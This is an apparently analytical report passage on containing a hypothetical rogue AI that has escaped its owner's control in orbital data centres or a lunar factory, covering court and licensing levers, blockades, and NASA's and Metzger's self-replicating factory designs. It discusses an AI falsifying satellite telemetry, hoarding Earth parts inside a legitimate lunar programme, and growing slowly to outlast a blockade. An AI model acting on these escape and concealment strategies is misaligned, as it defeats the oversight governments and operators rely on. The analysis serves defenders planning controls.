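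The reply seems right for an orbital data centre that obeys its owner, because police can reach the people who send it commands even if they cannot reach the satellite. A company could make this harder by moving to a country with lax rules, but it would still need chips and rockets from a small number of suppliers, and sanctions can apply to those.

The reply fails for a rogue AI because it assumes that the company can carry out the court's order. If SpaceX had lost control of Starmind, a judge could fine the company every day and the satellites would keep running. Even the threat of bankruptcy would not affect software that had no stake in the company. SpaceX would be a victim, and probably the defenders' most useful ally.

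Some of the means of pressure would still work, though in a different form. A court could no longer get the satellites switched off, but it could make the company hand over its source code, keys and test hardware, and lend its engineers to the effort. It could also order SpaceX to stop Starlink from carrying the AI's traffic. Sanctions would still deter chip dealers and launch companies. Fines and arrests would work against paid helpers or a front company if investigators could find them. Withdrawing the licence would remove the legal basis for supplying or communicating with the satellites, though it would not stop them from transmitting. Refusing launches would be as effective as before, because it never relied on the satellites responding to commands.

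SpaceX's size makes these levers both stronger and more fragile. It would build and launch Starmind and carry its traffic, and since taking over xAI it also develops advanced AI models. One court order could therefore cover almost everything the outpost needed. But an AI that had gained influence inside SpaceX might weaken all of these levers at once, and the company's lawyers might unknowingly be defending that AI. The Chinese government would hold the same levers over China's satellites.

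Governments would also have to notice that the owner had lost control. The FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have come down and how often they have avoided collisions, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX would compile those reports largely from data its satellites sent down, which an AI on board could falsify. Radar and telescopes on the ground can check a satellite's position but not what its chips are computing.

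A government's legal leverage is greatest before launch, when it can still require a dead man's switch or a separate computer that can cut the chips' power. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' applications for orbital data centres. It has another opportunity with Starmind, because SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final debris plan before it can use the four bands above 600 km, which hold nearly all the satellites in its own layout. The FCC probably could not attach conditions about AI to that approval without a new law. SpaceX would probably object to them, since it told the FCC in March that the agency had no jurisdiction even over the satellites' brightness.

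## A lunar factory: how long it would need parts from Earth

An orbital data centre cannot make spare parts, so it can only shrink once launches stop. A factory on the Moon could make many of its own parts and might keep growing during a blockade. How long it needed parts from Earth would depend on its closure, the share of its parts it could make itself.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

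*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a NASA-sponsored study that lasted about ten weeks in the summer of 1980, includes a design for a lunar factory that copies itself. Such a factory needs closure of matter, energy and information, which means it has to make its own parts, generate its own power and direct its own work. Making the parts is the main difficulty, since a rogue AI running on the Moon could direct the work, and solar panels are among the easier things to make from lunar soil.

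A factory with full closure must make every part it contains and, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, every tool needed to make those parts. If it cannot make ball bearings, for example, it needs a grinding machine, whose hard wheels and precise gauges may require more new machines. NASA's team calculated that the list stops at a finite set of machines if making each part requires fewer than one new part on average, but grows forever if it requires more than one. Industry on Earth evidently meets the first condition, since it builds all its own machinery, but the team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy could be.

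Scarce elements cause a separate problem. For each element n, the team calculated an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that a factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2% iron, so making a kilogram of a machine that is half iron takes about 4 kg of soil. The same soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so making a kilogram of a machine that is 1% copper would take about 750 kg. If the factory dug only 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machine, it could supply 99% of the machine's mass but only 2% of the copper for its wiring.

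NASA's team found this pattern in all three lists of materials it tested. Processing 2 to 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery gave more than 90% closure. Getting the rest took between ten and a thousand times as much soil. In a conference paper on the same factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) suggested that stopping at 90 to 95% and importing the remainder might be more economical. That is sensible advice for a space agency, but a rogue AI that followed it would be exposed to a blockade.

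Engineers call the parts a lunar factory would still need from Earth "vitamin parts". They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Their low weight would make them easier for an AI to hoard or smuggle. A factory that imported 4% of its mass would need only 4 tonnes of parts for every 100 tonnes of new machinery.

### NASA's 100-tonne seed

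The factory in NASA's design starts as a 100-tonne "seed". Five robots melt soil with focused sunlight to pave a platform 120 metres across, and others dig and haul more soil to chemical plants, which use hydrofluoric acid to separate metals and silicon. Other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the factory would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power, a range that shows how rough the design was.

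The seed would take a year to unpack. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year, and each copy would do the same, so the total would double annually. By the tenth year it would reach about 51,000 tonnes, 512 times the starting amount.

The report's closure estimate of 90 to 96% comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% is the vitamin parts, which must come from Earth. The team aimed for 100% closure in its own factory and reached it on paper by using fewer elements. American industry used 84 elements, and a lunar factory that extracted all of them would have to process 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on the factory's chemistry, estimates that such a factory would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. A design that used only 18 elements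 would need 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery and could copy itself in one year.

Even then, there was barely enough hydrogen. The appendix assumes that the seed processes 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, which contains about 200 kg of hydrogen. Water for the chemical plants would take 39% of this, ammonia 27% and various acids most of the rest, leaving 5% for leaks. One large leak could stop the factory. If hydrogen ran short, the team planned to import a little from Earth or accept slower growth. Probes have since found ice near the lunar poles, so a factory there should have far more hydrogen, as well as nitrogen and carbon.

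The 100% figure applies only to raw materials, meaning that the soil contains enough of each element and that the team knew of a chemical process for extracting it. The team did not list every part in the factory and check that the factory could make it. The design included a microelectronics plant, which would need extremely pure silicon, but according to the appendix, the team had not thoroughly investigated how to purify it. The NASA study is therefore good evidence that the Moon has the right ingredients, but much weaker evidence that a 100-tonne factory could turn them into working computers.

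### Metzger's generations of machines

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) drops the requirement that the first machines be able to copy themselves. In its plan, rockets deliver a small set of advanced equipment, which builds a larger set of cruder equipment from lunar soil. Each generation then improves on the last. The paper compares this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working back up to those of the 2000s within a few decades.

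The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has a power station, five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots operated remotely from Earth. Early lunar alloys would be weak, so in the model the next generation's machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals.

| Generation | Who runs the robots | What the Moon makes | Where the electronics come from |
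|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | People, by remote control or from a lunar base | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth, inside finished machines |
| 2.0 | People, by remote control | The same, in larger amounts | Earth, as complete electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | People, by remote control | Plastics, rubbers and some chemicals as well | Crude components from the Moon, boxes from Earth |
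| 3.0 | People, with trials of autonomy | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Circuit boards and simple components from the Moon, chips from Earth |
| 4.0 | Mostly the robots, under close supervision | Layered and other advanced materials | As before, while the Moon builds chip-making machines |
| 5.0 | The robots, under loose supervision | Materials on a large scale | Chips from the Moon |
| 6.0 | The robots, almost alone | All necessary materials | The Moon |

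In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the lunar factory first makes chips in generation 5.0. The lithography machines that print the circuits onto silicon contain chips from Earth, and the first lunar chips hold fewer transistors than Earth's. Their target for the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in generation 3.0 to 95%, 99% and then 100% in generation 6.0. If each generation takes two years, as in their main examples, the factory makes its first chips about ten years after the first landing. If the whole programme takes 20 years, a figure they mention elsewhere, it makes them after about 17 years.

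The model's best-known figures come from two versions. In the smaller version, rockets land 12 tonnes in total, and lunar industry ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. The industry works at half speed, which keeps it near 100 tonnes until it no longer needs Earth. In the larger version, rockets land 41 tonnes and the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots.

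The smaller version would be difficult to blockade. After the first 7.7 tonnes, it needs only 4.3 tonnes from Earth over all its later generations. An AI that knew which parts it would need could land them all at the start. It probably would not know, because the later machines would depend on what had worked on the Moon, but even a rough guess could cover many of the parts.

The larger version depends on making almost everything on the Moon. It imports about 33 tonnes after the first set, less than 0.1% of the final mass. When Metzger and colleagues assumed that chips were never made on the Moon, the mass that had to be launched grew exponentially along with the industry. They took this as a reason to start making chips there as soon as possible. It also means that a government planning a blockade would find a launch ban most effective before generation 5.0.

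The growth figures are also sensitive to the assumptions. Cutting the time with solar power from 70% to 40% reduced growth by more than a factor of ten. If robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass needed from Earth rose from 41 to about 83 tonnes, unless the builders allowed another six to eight years. The 3D printers may be the biggest uncertainty. In the model, each one produces 0.5 kg an hour, but those on sale at the time produced only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take ten years, and the first lunar chips would be half a century away. According to the paper, printing moulds and casting most parts in metal should avoid this delay, because casting is much faster.

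### How far a stockpile would go

An AI that expected a blockade would store imported parts in advance. If imports are a fraction f of the mass of new machinery, a store of S tonnes supports S/f tonnes of growth. The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real plan. Suppose a 12-tonne factory has 100 tonnes of parts in store and needs imports for 4% of its new machinery. It can add 100/0.04, or 2,500 tonnes, before the blockade stops it growing. With M₀ as the starting mass and T as the doubling time, the parts last for

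t = T × log₂(1 + S / (f × M₀))

which gives 7.7 doublings at 4%.

| Imported share | Growth before parts run out | Doublings | If mass doubles every month | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 tonnes | 7.7 | 7.7 months | 7.7 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 10,000 tonnes | 9.7 | 9.7 months | 9.7 years | 49 years |

Cutting the imported share of new mass to a quarter allows four times as much growth, but only two more doublings. Seizing half the store of imported parts would bring the limit forward by about one doubling time, which could be a month or five years. If defenders kept the AI from storing more than 10 tonnes, a factory that imports 4% of its new mass would stop growing after adding about 250 tonnes, or 4.4 doublings.

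A doubling time of one year matches NASA's design. One month looks too fast for any machinery in these studies. The eight printers in Metzger's first set, working 70% of the time at the model's high speed, would need nearly four months to print the set's own mass, or more than nine months if the alloys were poor. Five years might be realistic if the factory broke down often or the AI had to learn by trial and error.

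Fast growth would use up the store of imported parts sooner. If the factory doubled in size every month, it would run out in under eight months. It would weigh 2,500 tonnes by then, but would have had very little time to learn how to make chips. If it doubled every five years, it would still be small after a decade, but it would have almost 40 years to learn to do without Earth. A blockade therefore puts the most pressure on a fast-growing factory, and a patient AI might deliberately grow slowly.

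It could also save parts for repairs. Growing from 12 to 1,000 tonnes, with 4% of the added mass imported, would use about 40 tonnes of the store. If a tenth of the machinery then wore out each year, repairs would take 4 tonnes of imported parts a year, and the remaining 60 tonnes would last 15 years.

In practice f would fall as the factory became able to make more of its own parts. Electronics account for about 390 kg of Metzger's first set, or 5% of its mass. If they remained at 5% and the factory made nine-tenths of them, as in generation 3.0, f would be 0.5% and 100 tonnes of parts from Earth would support 20,000 tonnes of growth. But this assumes that the AI has stored the right mix of parts. A factory with tonnes of spare chips could still stop for lack of one kind of valve or sensor. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) makes a similar point about bases for people, where processing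 local material reduces the need for shipments but may leave the base dependent on a plant controller that nobody there can replace.

A 100-tonne store would also be hard to hide. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching about four into low Earth orbit. The store would therefore require launching about 400 tonnes, roughly 15% of all the spacecraft mass launched worldwide in 2025. An AI would have a better chance of building it up inside a legitimate lunar programme, where a large supply of spares would look prudent.

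### What people have tested

Most tests have dealt with single steps, and nearly all took place on Earth. Metzger's team and its partners tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. In 2023 the American company Blue Origin said it had made solar cells and wire from imitation lunar soil. In 2025 NASA sent a drill to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, but the lander carrying it fell on its side. The drill moved as intended but could not reach the ground.

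*FarView* (2024) proposes a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, with antennas made there by robots. The robots would evaporate aluminium and let it settle on the ground in thin strips. The developers have made one such strip on imitation soil in a vacuum chamber. They also propose making solar cells in much the same way, and project that they could make 100 kilowatts of panels per lunar day (about a month on Earth). One lunar day's production would be enough to power Metzger's first set of machines, which needs 64 kilowatts. NASA's seed, which needs a nominal 1.7 megawatts, would take 17 lunar days, or about 16 months. The cells would be less efficient than those made on Earth and last about ten years.

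Computer chips need much purer silicon than solar cells do. Silicon makes up about a fifth of lunar soil, but *Lunar Resources* (2014) says the purity needed for chips may be difficult to achieve on the Moon. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) still listed making silicon wafers there as a research question. The unknowns it lists are which method might work, how fast the crystals would grow and how many defects they would have. The Moon's weak gravity might help by allowing larger and better crystals than Earth's gravity does, while still letting materials flow down through the equipment.

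Governments have announced plans that are modest compared with either factory. As of 2025, China planned to launch its Chang'e-8 mission around 2029, partly to try making bricks from lunar soil. Bricks are useful for landing pads and radiation shelters, but they do little for closure, because a blockade would not depend on stopping shipments of bricks. Nobody has yet run mining, refining, manufacture and assembly together on the Moon, even with imported chips.

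### Would an AI get there much faster?

Metzger and colleagues expected lunar industry to progress rapidly, partly because people on Earth have already invented most of the technology it would need, and partly because once one robot has learned a skill, the others can copy it. They expected that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The robots would only need to be able to learn from success and failure, a level of ability that Metzger and colleagues compared to that of mice and expected by 2030.

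A highly capable AI would strengthen this case. It could simulate thousands of designs, rehearse the work in factories on Earth before anyone suspected it, and direct every robot on the Moon without the 2.5-second delay that operators on Earth face. It could also redesign machines to use materials found on the Moon. *Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) goes through a spacecraft system by system and concludes that lunar material could supply all the major ones. Aluminium would replace copper in the wiring, glass cloth would replace plastic insulation, and motors would use magnets of aluminium, nickel and cobalt instead of rare earths. The nickel and cobalt would come from the remains of metallic asteroids in some craters. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that adding asteroid material would allow full physical closure.

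The main objection to these arguments about materials and designs is that lunar processes need physical testing. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) describes some of the difficulties. Plastics and lubricants can give off vapour in a vacuum, which rules out many common ones. The fine, abrasive dust affects every machine, and low gravity may change how printed layers stick together. Ellery leaves two questions for later work: how natural impurities would affect the metals, and what happens when alloys lack ingredients the Moon cannot supply. An AI could plan better experiments, but it would still have to wait for furnaces to heat, crystals to grow and bearings to wear out. Away from the poles, it would also lose solar power for two weeks of every month.

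Chips would be the hardest parts to make on the Moon. Metzger's plan sets aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment in generation 3.0 just to build dust-free laboratories for making them. The most advanced chips depend on thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries, and no country makes them entirely on its own. The Soviet Union had many engineers and most of the elements it needed, but it still copied American computers and smuggled in Western chip-making equipment. An AI would not have all of the Soviet Union's problems, such as poor incentives and secrecy between ministries, but it would still need lenses, ultra-pure chemicals and measuring instruments, each with its own supply chain.

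Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study of the 1970s that foresaw a factory that could reproduce itself and in which ten people would do the work of 750. In 1981 Freitas and Zachary wanted designs that a dedicated research effort could achieve within about two decades. More than four decades later, robots help build robots, but the parts come from other factories. But nobody made the dedicated effort they had in mind, so the delay is weaker evidence of physical difficulty than it might seem.

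AI would probably speed up some parts of the work much more than others. Structures, motors and solar cells need few rare materials and tolerate rough workmanship, so a capable AI might make most of a factory's mass on the Moon within a few years of landing. Simple chips for controlling machines could follow in a decade or so. That is Metzger's fast schedule, which assumes steady deliveries. Under a blockade, an AI would have to get every step right with the equipment it had already landed. If the sceptics are right about the untested processes, several decades is more likely.

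By making simple chips, the factory could stop relying on Earth long before it could make chips that run a modern AI. NASA's 1980 design needed about 34 gigabytes to store a full description of the factory, less than half the memory of one Nvidia H100. Ellery proposes controlling machines without chips, using vacuum tubes, the glass switches in early computers. These need only nickel, glass, a little tungsten and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Tubes could work for a motor or a furnace, but replacing the 80 billion transistors in an H100 with tubes weighing 10 grams each would take 800,000 tonnes of them.

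A rogue AI on the Moon might therefore build more robots and solar panels every year while still running on chips it had brought from Earth. These would gradually fail, as they would in an orbital data centre, but probably more slowly, because robots on the Moon could replace broken cables and power supplies and bury the computers under soil to protect them from radiation. Unless it learned to make advanced chips, the AI could double its factory many times and still have less computing power than when it landed.
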